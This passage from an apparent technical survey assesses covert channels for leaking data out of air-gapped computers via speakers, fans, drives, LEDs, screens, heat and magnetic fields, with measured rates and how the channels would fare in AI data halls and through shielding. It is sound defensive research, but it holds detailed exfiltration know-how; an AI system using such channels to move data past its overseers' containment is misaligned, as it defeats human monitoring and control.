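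Hanspach and Goetz measured the range by gradually moving two laptops apart, face to face, in a corridor about 25 m long. At about 20 bit/s, messages sent with a signal just below 20 kHz arrived without errors at 19.7 m. When they moved the whole signal above 20 kHz, the range fell to 8.2 m, partly because the laptops' audio hardware is weaker at those frequencies. The usual summary of their result, 20 bit/s over 20 m, therefore applies only to the lower-frequency signal, which a young person with good hearing might notice. They say that much higher rates are possible over short distances, but 20 bit/s worked best at 5 m and beyond.

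Infected machines can extend the range by relaying messages. Hanspach and Goetz spread the five laptops around offices and laboratories, with links of 2.8 to 6.2 m, and had each laptop pass messages to the next. A packet held up to 11 characters and took about six seconds to send, so a link carried a little under two characters per second. Crossing three links took 18 seconds. In one test, a keylogger (software that records keystrokes) sent its recordings through the other laptops, and the last one forwarded them by email.

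Every link needed a clear line of sight. Bouncing the sound off walls and doors did not work, and a person walking between two laptops could interrupt a transmission. The software resent interrupted packets up to three times, and every packet eventually arrived. Conversation in the room made little difference. Filtering out audio above 18 kHz stopped the inaudible signal.

### The BadBIOS claim

In October 2013, shortly before Hanspach and Goetz first published their results, the security researcher Dragoș Ruiu described malware that became known as BadBIOS. He said it infected the firmware that starts a computer, worked on Windows, Mac, Linux and BSD machines, spread on USB drives, and let infected machines communicate across an air gap through their speakers and microphones.

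Robert Graham, another security researcher, examined each claimed feature and found it plausible. Paul Ducklin, who wrote for the security company Sophos, thought the claims could be an elaborate hoax. Ruiu then released data from his machines, and the supposed signs of infection turned out to be normal. Nobody has since confirmed that the malware existed.

The sound link was one of the more believable parts of the story, since Hanspach and Goetz had built one from ordinary laptops. But their link did not show that anyone had written the malware. Evidence for that had to come from the reportedly infected machines, and what came from them did not support the claim. Sound also cannot infect a clean computer by itself, because the computer must already be running software that decodes it. Even between two infected machines, sending a one-megabyte program at 20 bit/s would take more than four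 and a half days, so such a link would suit short commands and passwords.

Documented attacks have used simpler means than sound. The malware frameworks that ESET counted all moved data on USB media, as Guri (2024) points out in *PIXHELL Attack*, a paper on sound from computer screens.

### Speakers as microphones, and a watch as the receiver

Some secure sites ban microphones but allow speakers or headphones. Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2018) showed in *MOSQUITO* that such a ban does not close the acoustic channel. A speaker uses a coil and a magnet to move a diaphragm, and it also works in reverse, because sound moves the diaphragm and produces a small voltage. Many audio chips let software turn a headphone socket into an input, so malware can record through ordinary headphones as well as send through them. Most modern PC speakers can only send, because they contain an amplifier that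 blocks the reverse path.

Guri and colleagues sent 166 bit/s between two loudspeakers 3 m apart, with 1% of the bits wrong. At 4 to 9 m, they had to cut the rate to 10 bit/s to get the same error rate. The signal reached about 3 m between two pairs of headphones, which is enough for neighbouring desks. Their paper's conclusion gives 10 to 166 bit/s at 8 m, but the measurements support only the lower figure at that distance.

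Aim also matters, because a loudspeaker concentrates high frequencies into a beam. This begins roughly where the wavelength matches the width of the speaker cone, at about 3,400 Hz for a 10 cm cone. At 18 kHz the wavelength is less than 2 cm, and the signal dropped considerably when the receiving speaker was 30 degrees or more off to the side.

Guri (2025), in *SmartAttack*, used a smartwatch as the receiver, which could matter at a site that collects phones at the door but overlooks watches. The computer still needs speakers. With a laptop sending at 5 bit/s, the watch received every bit at distances up to 9 m. At 50 bit/s, 12.5% of the bits were wrong at 6 m. Guri estimates that the wearer's sleeve or wrist weakens the signal by an extra 10 to 15 dB, and the torso by more than 30 dB. Typing did not interfere much, because most of its noise is at lower frequencies.

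The error rates in *SmartAttack* need some caution. At 50 bit/s they go from 0% at 7 m to 100% at 8 m, then back to 0% at 9 m. All the rates are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each test sent only about 24 bits. A test that short can easily show no errors when the true error rate is 10%. At 50 bit/s, the laptop and a pair of passive speakers also have identical error rates at each of the nine distances, which is very unlikely for separate measurements. A few bits per second across a room is still believable, because it agrees with earlier work on laptops and speakers.

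### Computers without speakers

Stricter sites remove the speakers and disable the audio hardware, which researchers call an audio gap. In response, Guri's group looked for other computer parts whose noise can be controlled by software.

A fan's blades produce a tone whose frequency is the number of blades times the number of turns per second. A seven-bladed fan at 1,000 revolutions per minute hums at about 117 Hz, and speeding it up makes the tone higher and louder. In *Fansmitter*, Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016) sent ones and zeros by switching a processor fan between two speeds. A phone received 15 bits per minute from 1 m away and 10 bits per minute from 4 m. They also report 10 bits per minute at 8 m, although the accompanying text gives the distance as 4 m.

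At the fastest setting, the malware did not hold either fan speed, and each bit took about four seconds because the fan needed that long to speed up or slow down. A slower, less noticeable setting sent 3 bits per minute. Guri and colleagues illustrate each rate with a single run of eight bits and give no error rates, so the figures show that the method can work, but not how reliably.

A hard drive's platters spin at a constant speed and produce a steady hum that software cannot change. The arm that carries the read heads makes noise only when it moves, and malware can control its movement. Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016), in *DiskFiltration*, used this noise to send 180 bits per minute, or 3 bit/s, to a phone up to 2 m away. That is 12 times the best fan rate, which makes sense because the arm can move to the next track in about half a millisecond. They argued that the threat was widespread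 because hard drives outsold solid-state drives by 416 million to 154 million in 2015. That argument is weaker now that more computers use solid-state drives, which have no moving parts and make practically no noise.

Power supplies are harder to remove. They convert mains electricity by switching current on and off, typically at least 20,000 times a second, and the changing currents make coils and capacitors vibrate slightly and emit sound. Malware controls the pitch by making the processor start and stop work in a rhythm, the same method COVID-bit uses to control its radio signal. In *POWER-SUPPLaY*, Guri (2020) used this method to play part of "Happy Birthday" through a power supply, with a program that needed no special privileges.

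The abstract of that paper gives a maximum of 50 bit/s and a distance of 5 m, but no machine achieved both at once. A small desktop sent 50 bit/s without errors up to 60 cm, but at 1 m 10% of the bits were wrong. At 20 bit/s it had no errors up to 2 m. Another PC reached 6 m at 5 bit/s, with 1.2% of the bits wrong.

The electronics in a screen produce sound for similar reasons. White pixels use more power than black ones, so a pattern of black and white stripes makes the power draw rise and fall as the screen draws its rows, and the coils and capacitors hum at a matching frequency. In the *PIXHELL* tests, a phone or laptop picked up the signal at about 2 m. At that distance and 20 bit/s, the signal from four screens was 13 to 27 dB above the noise, but Guri gives no error rates.

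Anyone looking at the screen would see the stripes. Malware can make them nearly black, but the darkest patterns reduced the signal from 33–37 dB above the noise to 4–6 dB. As with the video-cable attacks, it would be easier to transmit after everyone has gone home.

The table pairs each rate with a distance at which the researchers tested it, as far as the papers allow.

| Sound source | Source | Data rate | Distance | Receiver |
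|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop speakers, just below 20 kHz | Hanspach and Goetz | about 20 bit/s | 19.7 m | Laptop microphone |
| Laptop speakers, above 20 kHz | Hanspach and Goetz | about 20 bit/s | 8.2 m | Laptop microphone |
| Loudspeaker | Guri and colleagues | 166 bit/s | 3 m | Loudspeaker used as a microphone |
| Loudspeaker | Guri and colleagues | 10 bit/s | 4–9 m | Loudspeaker used as a microphone |
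| Laptop speakers | Guri | 5 bit/s | 9 m | Smartwatch |
| Processor fan | Guri and colleagues | 0.25 bit/s | 1 m | Phone |
| Hard-drive arm | Guri and colleagues | 3 bit/s | up to 2 m | Phone |
| Power supply | Guri | 50 bit/s | 60 cm | Phone |
| Power supply | Guri | 5 bit/s | 6 m | Phone |
| Screen | Guri | 5–20 bit/s | about 2 m | Phone or laptop |

### Why sound is slow

The near-ultrasonic range is too narrow to carry megabits per second. It is only 6 kHz wide, compared with the 20 MHz that the TrojPix receiver took from a video cable. But if the signal is 20 dB above the noise, its capacity under the Shannon–Hartley formula is still about 40 kbit/s, hundreds of times more than any of these teams achieved.

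*MOSQUITO* gives a theoretical capacity of only 300 to 600 bit/s above 18 kHz, but this may be the capacity of a single 100 Hz slice of the spectrum. Guri and colleagues split the spectrum into slices of that width, and Shannon's formula gives about the same figures for one slice with a signal 8 to 18 dB above the noise. If they calculated the figures this way, the whole range could carry many times more. Carrara's faster sound channels also suggest that higher rates are possible.

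Echoes explain part of the gap. Sound travels at about 340 m/s, so an echo that takes a 6 m detour off a wall arrives about 18 milliseconds late, while a radio wave on the same detour would be 20 nanoseconds late. At 166 bit/s each bit lasts 6 milliseconds, so the echo overlaps the third bit after the one that produced it. At 20 bit/s each bit lasts 50 milliseconds, so most of this echo overlaps the bit it came from. A sender can wait for the echoes to die away, which slows transmission, or use more elaborate signals that need better speakers and more processing.

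Fans transmit data slowly because a heavy rotor takes time to change speed, and better encoding can't make it change much faster. Power supplies and screens respond quickly but make faint sounds, so their data rates drop as soon as the microphone moves away. Background noise affects all of these channels, although speech and music have little energy above 18 kHz. Noise is a bigger problem for fans because their tones are at a few hundred hertz, the same range as voices, ventilation and other fans.

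### What is left in a data hall

All the experiments in the table took place in offices, corridors and laboratories. Recent papers do not appear to include a measurement of sound carrying data out of a working data hall. Some work covers sound sent into a data centre. For example, *On Distributed Sensing and Adversarial Localization of Narrowband Acoustic Sources* (2026) describes an attacker who plays a tone at an offshore data centre and shakes its hard drives until they fail to read or write. We can learn little from this about how well a phone could pick out one server's noise among hundreds.

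Servers generally have no loudspeakers, and data halls have few screens, so the remaining sound sources are fans, drives and power supplies. An air-cooled hall has many fans, but the noise there hides the sound of any one of them. In the fastest *Fansmitter* test, the processor fan's tone changed by only about 30 Hz, and a receiver would have to detect a similar shift while neighbouring fans changed speed independently. Malware on many servers could make the signal louder by changing all their fans together, but it would first have to control the fans, and in most servers a separate management chip sets their speed.

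Liquid cooling removes many of the fans, and Guri and colleagues list it as a countermeasure. Solid-state drives take away the moving arm, although a hall may still keep hard drives for bulk storage. (Ultrasonic transducers that an intruder has planted, which can signal through air, metal or coolant, do not depend on any of these parts.)

Power supplies remain a possible source of sound in either kind of hall. Guri tested one IBM server. With the phone 20 cm away, its signal was only 10 to 20 dB above the noise, compared with 30 to 35 dB for the better desktops, and he left it out of the data-rate tests. Its usable sound was between 8 and 17 kHz, which people can hear. AI servers draw much more power and might be louder, but some racks feed several servers from shared power supplies, which would make it harder for one machine to control the sound.

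Loud cooling would reduce the rate further but not necessarily stop the signal. If a sender is already close to its limit and the noise at its frequency rises by 30 dB, each bit takes about a thousand times as long to send. An attacker could recover some of the lost rate by putting the microphone against the rack. Liquid cooling could help the attacker, because it removes much of the noise that would otherwise drown out the power supplies. Without measurements, a reasonable guess is a few bits per second at very close range in a quiet hall, and far less in a loud one.

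Sound is more practical in the control room, where staff have laptops, headphones and monitors. The laptop network was about 100,000 times slower than TrojPix's file transfers, but a sound channel needs only a phone or watch that an employee carries in every day, not a special radio.

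## Light from status LEDs, screens and infrared cameras

Light can carry data faster than sound and reach a receiver across the street, but anything opaque blocks it. The usual source is a status LED (light-emitting diode), the small lamp that shows whether a computer, keyboard or network switch is on or busy.

### Lamps that give away the data by themselves

Loughry and Umphress (2002), in *Information Leakage from Optical Emanations*, sorted status lamps by what an observer can learn from them. A Class I lamp shows only a device's state, such as whether the power is on, which is one bit at most. A Class II lamp shows how active the device is, so an observer can tell when data is moving and roughly how much. A Class III lamp flickers in step with the data, so anyone who records the flicker accurately enough can read the data.

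Class III lamps leak data as an unintended result of low-cost design. The serial links that connected modems to computers send bits one after another as two voltage levels. Designers ran the "transmitted data" lamp from the same kind of fast logic chip that handles such signals, so the lamp went on for each zero and off for each one. An LED responds within tens of nanoseconds, while a bit at 9,600 bit/s lasts about 104 microseconds, so the lamp could reproduce every bit. This is a side channel, so it needs no malware. A person sees only a flicker, but a light sensor and an inexpensive standard chip can recover the original data.

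Loughry and Umphress held a sensor against the lamps of 39 devices and found Class III behaviour in 14, mostly modems and similar equipment. They then tested a few of the modems from a distance, with the sensor behind a 10 cm lens, and could read data sent at 9,600 bit/s from at least 20 m away. They also report recovering data without errors at up to 56 kbit/s, but the long-range tests stopped at 19.2 kbit/s, so the higher figure probably comes from a sensor touching the lamp. They did not measure error rates at a distance.

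Their most worrying example was an encryption device that banks used for wire transfers and cash machines. The circuit diagram in its manual showed the data lights on the unencrypted side, so they would have revealed the data the device was meant to protect.

None of the local-network or storage devices had a Class III lamp. Loughry and Umphress traced this to pulse stretchers, circuits that keep a lamp lit for at least several milliseconds so that people can notice a brief event. Even an old 10 Mbit/s network carries tens of thousands of bits in that time, so the lamp shows only that there was activity. They recommended adding the same circuit to fix Class III lamps. Networks in modern data centres are far faster, so an attacker there can't expect the lamps to reveal data by themselves and needs malware to make them signal.

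### Making the lamps signal

Malware usually cannot switch a hard-drive LED directly, but it can make the LED blink by reading from the disk, because the motherboard lights it whenever the drive is working. In *LED-it-GO*, a long read kept the LED on for more than half a second and a very short one for about 0.2 milliseconds. The malware sent up to 4,000 bit/s to a photodiode (a light sensor) up to several metres away. People cannot see flicker that fast, and drive LEDs normally blink often. Guri's group could also identify the signals at night from outside the building, 20 m away, but gave no data rate for that distance. They describe the sender as ordinary user-level code, but the prototype read the disk directly and cleared the operating system's cache, which normally requires administrator rights on Linux.

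*xLED* describes taking control of the status LEDs on three home Wi-Fi routers, which the paper concedes are not typical of air-gapped networks. The attacker has to alter the router's firmware or log in to it from an infected computer. One LED sent 32 bits to a photodiode in 9 milliseconds, or about 3.6 kbit/s. With only 32 bits sent, the stated error rate of "under 5%" means that at most one bit was wrong.

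Keyboard lamps are easier to control because software sets them directly. Loughry and Umphress sent 150 bit/s with one lamp and 450 bit/s with three. One version of their program waited until nobody had typed for four hours, and stopped as soon as somebody touched a key. In *CTRL-ALT-LED* (2019), Guri, Zadov and colleagues repeated the attack with four USB keyboards. Their abstract gives 3,000 bit/s per lamp with a photodiode, but in their table of errors, simple on–off signalling ran at 1,700 to 2,700 bit/s with 3% to 8% of the bits wrong. Using several brightness levels raised the rate to between 3,400 and 5,200 bit/s, with 1% to 7% wrong.

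A phone received data at 30 bit/s from three of the keyboards at up to 9.5 m, with no more than 1% of the bits wrong. The fourth had dimmer lamps and worked up to 6.5 m. *Exfiltration of Data from Air-gapped Networks via Unmodulated LED Status Indicators* (2017) describes a similar prototype that used a network camera as the receiver. Keyboard lamps rarely change in normal use, so anyone sitting at the desk is likely to notice them blinking.

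### The camera's limit

The gap between 30 bit/s and 3,000 bit/s comes from the receiver. A camera takes a fixed number of pictures per second, and each picture gives one brightness value for a small lamp, averaged over the exposure. The camera and the malware run on separate clocks, so a picture often starts during one bit and ends during the next. If each bit lasts as long as two pictures, at least one picture falls entirely within it. Guri and colleagues give the resulting limit as

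R = N × F / 2

R is the data rate in bits per second, N is the number of lamps that signal independently, and F is the number of pictures (frames) per second. The group needed two to three frames per bit in practice, so real rates can be a third lower than the formula gives.

A typical network switch has two LEDs per port, so a 48-port switch has 96. The table shows the bandwidth limit for one LED, for the LEDs on a keyboard or small router, and for all the LEDs on the switch.

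| Frames per second | 1 lamp | 3 lamps (keyboard) | 8 lamps (router) | 96 lamps (switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 bit/s | 45 bit/s | 120 bit/s | 1,440 bit/s |
| 60 | 30 bit/s | 90 bit/s | 240 bit/s | 2,880 bit/s |
| 120 | 60 bit/s | 180 bit/s | 480 bit/s | 5,760 bit/s |
| 240 | 120 bit/s | 360 bit/s | 960 bit/s | 11,520 bit/s |

The published single-lamp results fit the formula fairly well. A security camera and a webcam at 30 frames per second read 15 bit/s, and a GoPro sports camera, which can record 240 frames per second, read 100 to 120 bit/s. The eight-lamp rates in *xLED* are exactly eight times the single-lamp rates for every camera, so Guri's group probably calculated rather than measured them.

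The figures in the 96-lamp column are harder to reach because the camera has to distinguish every lamp. Lamps spread evenly along a switch 44 cm wide are about 4.6 mm apart. In a full-HD picture covering 4 m of the room, that is only about two pixels, and a ceiling camera that takes in a whole aisle would blur the lamps together. Diffraction also prevents a phone lens 2.5 mm wide from separating points of green light less than about 2.6 mm apart at 10 m, or 5 mm at 20 m. A larger lens aimed at one switch would solve both problems, but someone would have to install it there.

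The malware would also have to control the switch, because from an infected server it can only make the lamps at that server's port flicker, by sending traffic. Loughry and Umphress found that the front-panel lamps on two Cisco routers stayed lit for at least about 20 milliseconds. If each bit has to last that long, one such lamp can send about 50 bit/s, even when the receiver is a photodiode.

A photodiode can take a million readings per second, so the LED and the software that controls it limit the speed. But a photodiode measures only the total light that reaches it, so extra LEDs only add brightness levels. In *xLED*, seven LEDs produced eight distinguishable levels, or three bits per change, at a speed equivalent to 10 kbit/s. Even if a sensor could distinguish all 97 levels from 96 LEDs, each change would carry only 6.6 bits. The rate therefore grows only logarithmically with the number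 of LEDs, whereas with a camera, which records each LED separately, it grows in proportion.

Photodiodes need careful aiming, and room lighting interferes with them. Mains lamps in the United States flicker 120 times a second, and Loughry and Umphress found that harmonics of this flicker fell in the frequency range they needed. Sunlight is much brighter but steady, which makes it easier to filter out.

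(The camera formula assumes that the lamp is a small dot in the picture. Many cameras expose one row of pixels after another, so a lamp that fills much of the picture can send several bits per frame. An attacker would need to be very close to a status lamp to use this.)

### Infrared lamps on security cameras

Many security cameras have infrared lamps for night vision. People cannot see the light, but ordinary cameras can record it. Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici (2017), in *aIR-Jumper*, used malware on an organisation's internal network to control these lamps, and received 20 bit/s per camera at a distance of tens of metres. The lamps have a power of a few watts and often point at a public area, so an attacker in the street can record them. Filming the ground they illuminate can also be enough. Daylight swamps the infrared, so the attack works best at night.

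An attacker can also send messages in by flashing infrared light at the security camera, and malware with access to its video can decode them. Guri and colleagues give a rate of more than 100 bit/s from hundreds of metres to kilometres away. At 30 frames per second, reaching that rate would take several lamps or several brightness levels. The attacker could use this return path to ask for a failed message again.

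Publicity from Ben-Gurion University, where Guri works, mentions a video in which a camera leaks all of *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* "in just a few seconds". The novel is about 400,000 characters, or 3.2 million bits, and would take about 44 hours to send at 20 bit/s. The paper proposes using the outward link for passwords, PIN codes and encryption keys, which suit the measured speed much better.

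This attack works only if the malware can reach the cameras over a network and get past their passwords. A site can block that route by keeping its cameras on a separate network from its sensitive computers.

Zhou, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *IREXF*, proposed sending data out with infrared signals like those from television remote controls. A remote control sends only a few dozen bits per button press, which suggests the channel is slow. Most computers have no infrared transmitter, so an attacker would normally have to add one, and the channel would no longer be software-only.

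### Faint changes on a screen

Malware can also hide a signal in the picture on a monitor. *VisiSploit* (2016) showed that images too faint, or flickering too fast, for people to see can be recovered from a nearby camera's photographs. The hidden image can be a QR code, so a single photograph can capture many bits. The comparison table in *xLED* lists the data rate as below 100 bit/s.

*BRIGHTNESS* (Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici, 2020) changed the red component of every pixel by no more than 3%, which users cannot see, and signalled by switching between the two shades. A security camera and a webcam received 5 to 10 bit/s without errors at 1 to 9 m, with the room limiting the distance. A phone received only 1 bit/s, at 0.3 to 1.5 m. The whole screen acts as one light source, so the camera formula allows 15 bit/s at 30 frames per second, not far above the best result.

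The brightness signal weakened with the square of the distance, as theory predicts, so tripling the camera's distance leaves a ninth of it. Unlike blinking keyboard lights, this method works while someone is using the computer. A monitor's cable can leak data by radio much faster, and TrojPix sent files this way at about 2 Mbit/s, but that attack needs a laboratory-grade radio, while the brightness signal may need only an existing security camera.

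The table lists the main measurements. Several of the papers give a rate without a distance.

| Light source | Source | Data rate | Distance | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modem lamp, no malware | Loughry and Umphress | 9.6 kbit/s | at least 20 m | Photodiode with 10 cm lens |
| Hard-drive lamp | *LED-it-GO* | up to 4 kbit/s | zero to several metres | Photodiode |
| Hard-drive lamp | *LED-it-GO* | 15 bit/s | Not stated | Security camera or webcam |
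| Router lamp | *xLED* | 3.6 kbit/s | Not stated | Photodiode |
| Keyboard lamps | Guri and colleagues | 1.7–2.7 kbit/s | Not stated | Photodiode |
| Keyboard lamps | Guri and colleagues | 30 bit/s | 6.5–9.5 m | Phone |
| Infrared camera lamps | Guri and colleagues | 20 bit/s | tens of metres | Video camera |
| Screen brightness | Guri and colleagues | 5–10 bit/s | 1–9 m | Security camera or webcam |
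| Screen brightness | Guri and colleagues | 1 bit/s | 0.3–1.5 m | Phone |

### A real machine hall

Servers in a data center rarely have keyboards or monitors attached, but they have LEDs on their drives and network ports, and the switches have many more. Replacing hard drives with solid-state drives removes the noise of the moving arm but not the activity LED.

The difficulty is getting a receiver within sight of the light. Loughry and Umphress wrote when many organisations still kept their computers in glass-walled rooms, and they noted that many equipment racks were visible through office windows in the evening. Through such a window, a photodiode behind a telescope could probably read a drive lamp at thousands of bits per second from 20 m, because Loughry and Umphress's modem tests achieved more than that with the same kind of lamp. Large data centres usually have no windows in their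 machine halls, so an attacker there needs a camera inside.

That camera could be a technician's phone, which would record only while the technician can stand in front of the rack. A security camera would record around the clock, but the attacker must break into it or its recording system as well as the servers, and then get the video out of the building. If it records 30 frames per second with 20 racks in view, and malware in every rack blinks one group of lamps as a unit, the limit is 15 bit/s per rack, or 300 bit/s in total. Cabinet doors, cables and the camera's angle would all reduce this.

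Defenders can stop light much more easily than radio or sound. Covering a lamp with black tape or disconnecting it blocks the light completely, and *LED-it-GO* lists both measures as cheap. However, technicians can then no longer see at a glance which drive or port is busy or has failed. Guri and colleagues also suggest limiting how often software can change a keyboard lamp, for instance to once a second, which would slow the channel to about 1 bit/s per lamp. Malware could bypass a limit that runs on the infected computer, and an intruder could get around tape by laying a hidden optical fibre underneath it.

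## Heat, magnetic fields and vibration

A running computer warms the air around it, produces a magnetic field and shakes the desk it stands on. Malware can vary all three to send data, but they change slowly, and most experiments have run at a few bits per second or less. Researchers study them partly because the receivers are thermometers, compasses and motion sensors, which few sites treat as communication equipment. The magnetic field also passes through metal walls that block radio.

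### Heat

*BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015) demonstrated sending data by heat between two adjacent desktop computers. Offices with an air-gapped network often have this arrangement because employees need a separate computer for each network. The sending computer runs its processor hard, its fans blow out warm air, and a temperature sensor in the other computer, built in to protect it from overheating, detects the change.

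Each computer has a heat source and a temperature sensor, so the link works in both directions, though only one way at a time. In one demonstration, one computer sent the other a command to aim and fire a toy USB rocket. The link carried 1 to 8 bits per hour at distances up to 40 cm. At the top rate, sending a ten-character password would take ten hours.

Heat carries data slowly because a PC's case takes minutes to warm up and cool down. The sensors report whole degrees, so the sender has to raise the neighbouring PC's reading by at least 1 °C. With the cases touching, the first degree took three minutes, and each centimetre of gap added about 20 seconds. The heat then has to drain away, and a PC's own case needed one to three minutes to cool by a degree. One rise and fall therefore takes four to six minutes even under good conditions, which allows 10 to 15 per hour. Ben-Gurion University's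 *Stealing Data From Computers Using Heat* gives 3 to 20 minutes for sending a one, and usually longer for a zero.

Switching the processor faster does not help much, because a tenth of the heating time delivers a tenth of the heat and changes the neighbouring computer's temperature by about 0.1 °C instead of 1 °C. Using several temperature levels is slow, since a rise of 4 °C took 26 minutes. Even a receiver that could distinguish ten levels every three minutes would receive only about 66 bits per hour.

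A much stronger heat source adds little bandwidth. *HVACKer* (Mirsky, Guri and Elovici, 2017) used a building's air conditioning to send commands to a PC 3 m away. The air conditioner changed the PC's temperature reading by about 1.2 °C per minute, and the PC averaged its readings over a minute to detect changes smaller than a degree. At a minute and a half per bit, or 40 bits per hour, a 134-bit message took about three and a half hours. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives this rate in bits per second.) The channel only carries data into the PC, and the attacker first has to break into the air-conditioning controls.

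Guri's *HOTSPOT* replaces the second computer with a nearby phone, which senses heat from the air-gapped computer's processor and graphics chip and can pass the data on over the internet. Using a phone is easier to arrange than having two infected computers on neighbouring desks, but the phone also has to warm up and cool down.

Heat would probably travel even worse between servers. Their fans push cold air steadily through the rack, and moving air weakened the signal between desktops. Two PCs back to back, with cool air reaching them from the sides, warmed each other by no more than 1 °C in 40 minutes. In the middle of a room, where the warm exhaust could drift away, a 1 °C rise took about 25 minutes. Operators also keep server rooms at a constant temperature, so a regular rise and fall would stand out in their records.

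### Magnetic fields from the processor

A processor's current flows through wires from the power supply to the motherboard and produces a magnetic field around them. A busy processor draws more current than an idle one, so if malware switches the processor between busy and idle 20 times a second, the field rises and falls at 20 Hz. COVID-bit controls its radio signal in the same way, but at frequencies up to about 60 kHz.

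In *ODINI*, Guri and colleagues kept the field below 50 Hz and picked it up with a laboratory magnetometer. Their sender could also give each processor core its own frequency, so that several cores sent bits at once. More cores made the field stronger. The signal from a 12-core server was detectable at 150 cm, compared with 100 cm for the desktops and 50 cm for a laptop.

The best-supported range for *ODINI* is 1 m at 1 bit/s. At that rate, the server's data arrived without errors up to 1 m, and 20% of the bits were wrong at 1.2 m. At 40 bit/s, the data arrived without errors when the sensor touched the case, and 30% of the bits were wrong at 20 cm. *ODINI*'s own table nevertheless pairs its top rate, 40 bit/s, with its top distance, 1.5 m, and MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from an AI research institute, gives the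 same figures. But 1.5 m was the limit for detecting the server's signal at all. Guri and colleagues also show a short sequence from the server arriving at 1.5 m at 5 bit/s, which is hard to reconcile with the measured errors.

(The field strengths in *ODINI* are probably too high by a factor of about a thousand. The paper gives 0.99 millitesla at 10 cm from one desktop, some twenty times the Earth's field. A phone 5 cm from the same model of desktop later registered a change of only about 0.6 microtesla. A mistake in the units would not affect the signal-to-noise ratios.)

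The follow-up experiment, *MAGNETO* (Guri, Daidakulov and Elovici, 2018), used a phone as the receiver. Phones contain a magnetometer for their compass, which keeps working in airplane mode, and an app needs only basic permissions to read it. This sensor is much less suitable than the laboratory instrument. Data arrived without errors only within 3 cm of the computer at 5 bit/s, 5 cm at 1 bit/s and 10 cm at 0.2 bit/s. At 0.2 bit/s and 12.5 cm, 10% of the bits were wrong.

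Matyunin, Szefer and colleagues used a phone to pick up the magnetic field that a laptop, mainly its hard drive, produces when it reads or writes data (*Covert Channels Using Mobile Device's Magnetic Field Sensors*, 2016). According to Guri and colleagues, this channel carried between about 0.07 and 2 bit/s at up to 12 cm. Neither device needed altered firmware or privileged access. Laptops with solid-state drives lack the magnetic parts the method relies on.

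A program that repeatedly loads the processor for no visible reason may attract attention. *MagView* (2020), by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, avoids this by hiding the data in a video that makes the processor's load vary in the right pattern whenever somebody plays it. In *MagView++* (2024), by Ji et al., malware on a surveillance camera or a video-editing computer embeds the data, and the file travels over the internal network. Any computer that plays the file sends the signal without needing malware of its own, which is unusual among covert channels. A phone received 8.9 bit/s with 0.6% of the bits wrong, at a range of about 6 cm, and a dedicated receiver with a higher sampling rate reached 59 bit/s.

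AI servers draw far more current than these computers, so their fields should reach further. Because the field weakens with the cube of the distance, a source a thousand times stronger reaches only ten times as far. Malware that controlled the load of a whole rack would therefore reach about 10 m, compared with one metre in *ODINI*, if the noise stayed the same. The noise would probably increase, though, because other racks' loads also rise and fall at the same low frequencies.

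### Why slow fields pass through metal

A Faraday cage is an enclosure of metal sheet or mesh that blocks radio waves. A changing field drives currents in the metal, which produce an opposing field that cancels most of the original. Faster changes drive stronger currents. A steady magnetic field drives no currents, so a compass still works inside a cage.

Engineers describe this effect by the skin depth, the depth at which a field in the metal has fallen to 37% of its strength at the surface:

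δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

δ is the skin depth, ρ the metal's electrical resistivity, f the frequency and μ the metal's magnetic permeability, which measures how strongly it responds to a magnetic field. Each skin depth of metal costs the signal about 8.7 dB. Raising the frequency a hundredfold makes the skin depth ten times smaller. These are the values for copper:

| Frequency | Example | Skin depth in copper | Absorption in 1 mm of copper |
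|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | *ODINI* test signal | 15 mm | 0.6 dB |
| 50 Hz | Top of *ODINI*'s band | 9 mm | 0.9 dB |
| 60 kHz | Top of COVID-bit's range | 0.27 mm | 33 dB |
| 148.5 MHz | Full-HD video cable | 0.005 mm | about 1,600 dB |
| 800 MHz | Memory clock in BitJabber | 0.002 mm | about 3,800 dB |

The table includes only absorption. Real enclosures fall far short of thousands of decibels, because radio waves leak through doors, vents and cable openings. A closed box weakens slowly changing fields a little more than the table shows, because currents can flow all the way around it.

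Steel also has a much larger skin depth at low frequencies. MIRI gives a skin depth of about 7 micrometres for mild steel at 800 MHz, so a 1 mm sheet is about 140 skin depths thick. At 50 Hz the skin-depth formula gives roughly 1 to 2 mm, depending on the steel, so the same sheet is at most about one skin depth thick.

Guri and colleagues calculated that metal boxes with walls 0.5 to 3 mm thick weaken fields below 50 Hz by at most 5 dB. They also put a desktop in a Faraday cage and detected its 4.7 Hz signal a metre away. The signal was a steady tone, so the test did not measure how much data the field could carry. In *MAGNETO*, the phone received a signal 7.2 dB above the noise at 7 cm, and 5.6 dB above it inside a Faraday bag, a shielded pouch for phones.

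An attacker sending a signal through a good metal shield therefore has to use low frequencies. These leave little frequency bandwidth, and by the Shannon–Hartley formula capacity falls in proportion to it. COVID-bit reached 1,000 bit/s, but a millimetre of copper would cut its signal power at 60 kHz to about a two-thousandth. *ODINI*'s signal gets through almost intact, but its capacity at a distance is about 30 bit/s.

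The thicker the shield, the lower the frequency must be to get through it. Absorption in copper reaches 20 dB at about 23 kHz for a 1 mm wall, 2.5 kHz for 3 mm and 230 Hz for 1 cm. MIRI cites measurements with 1 cm of copper in which the transmitted field was nearly constant below 200 Hz and had vanished by 100 kHz. A thin shield could therefore still let through a few kilobits per second, given a strong enough transmitter. MIRI reports that purpose-built coils have sent 100 bit/s through 1 mm of aluminium. *ODINI* was slower than its thin shield would have allowed because its field was weak and its sensor was slow.

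MIRI aims to limit hidden traffic in a monitored AI data centre to a few kilobits per second. It leaves magnetic and thermal channels out of its proposed defences because they cannot carry much more than that. These channels still threaten a site that needs to protect a password or an encryption key, because 1 bit/s is enough to send a 256-bit key in under five minutes.

### Vibration

No fan is perfectly balanced, so a spinning fan shakes its computer slightly, once per turn. At 2,600 revolutions per minute it shakes about 43 times a second. In *AiR-ViBeR*, Guri (2020) signalled by changing the speed of a computer's case fan, and a phone on the same table picked up the vibration with its accelerometer, the sensor that detects movement. Apps need no permission to read this sensor, and web pages can read it too, so the attacker might not have to install anything on the phone.

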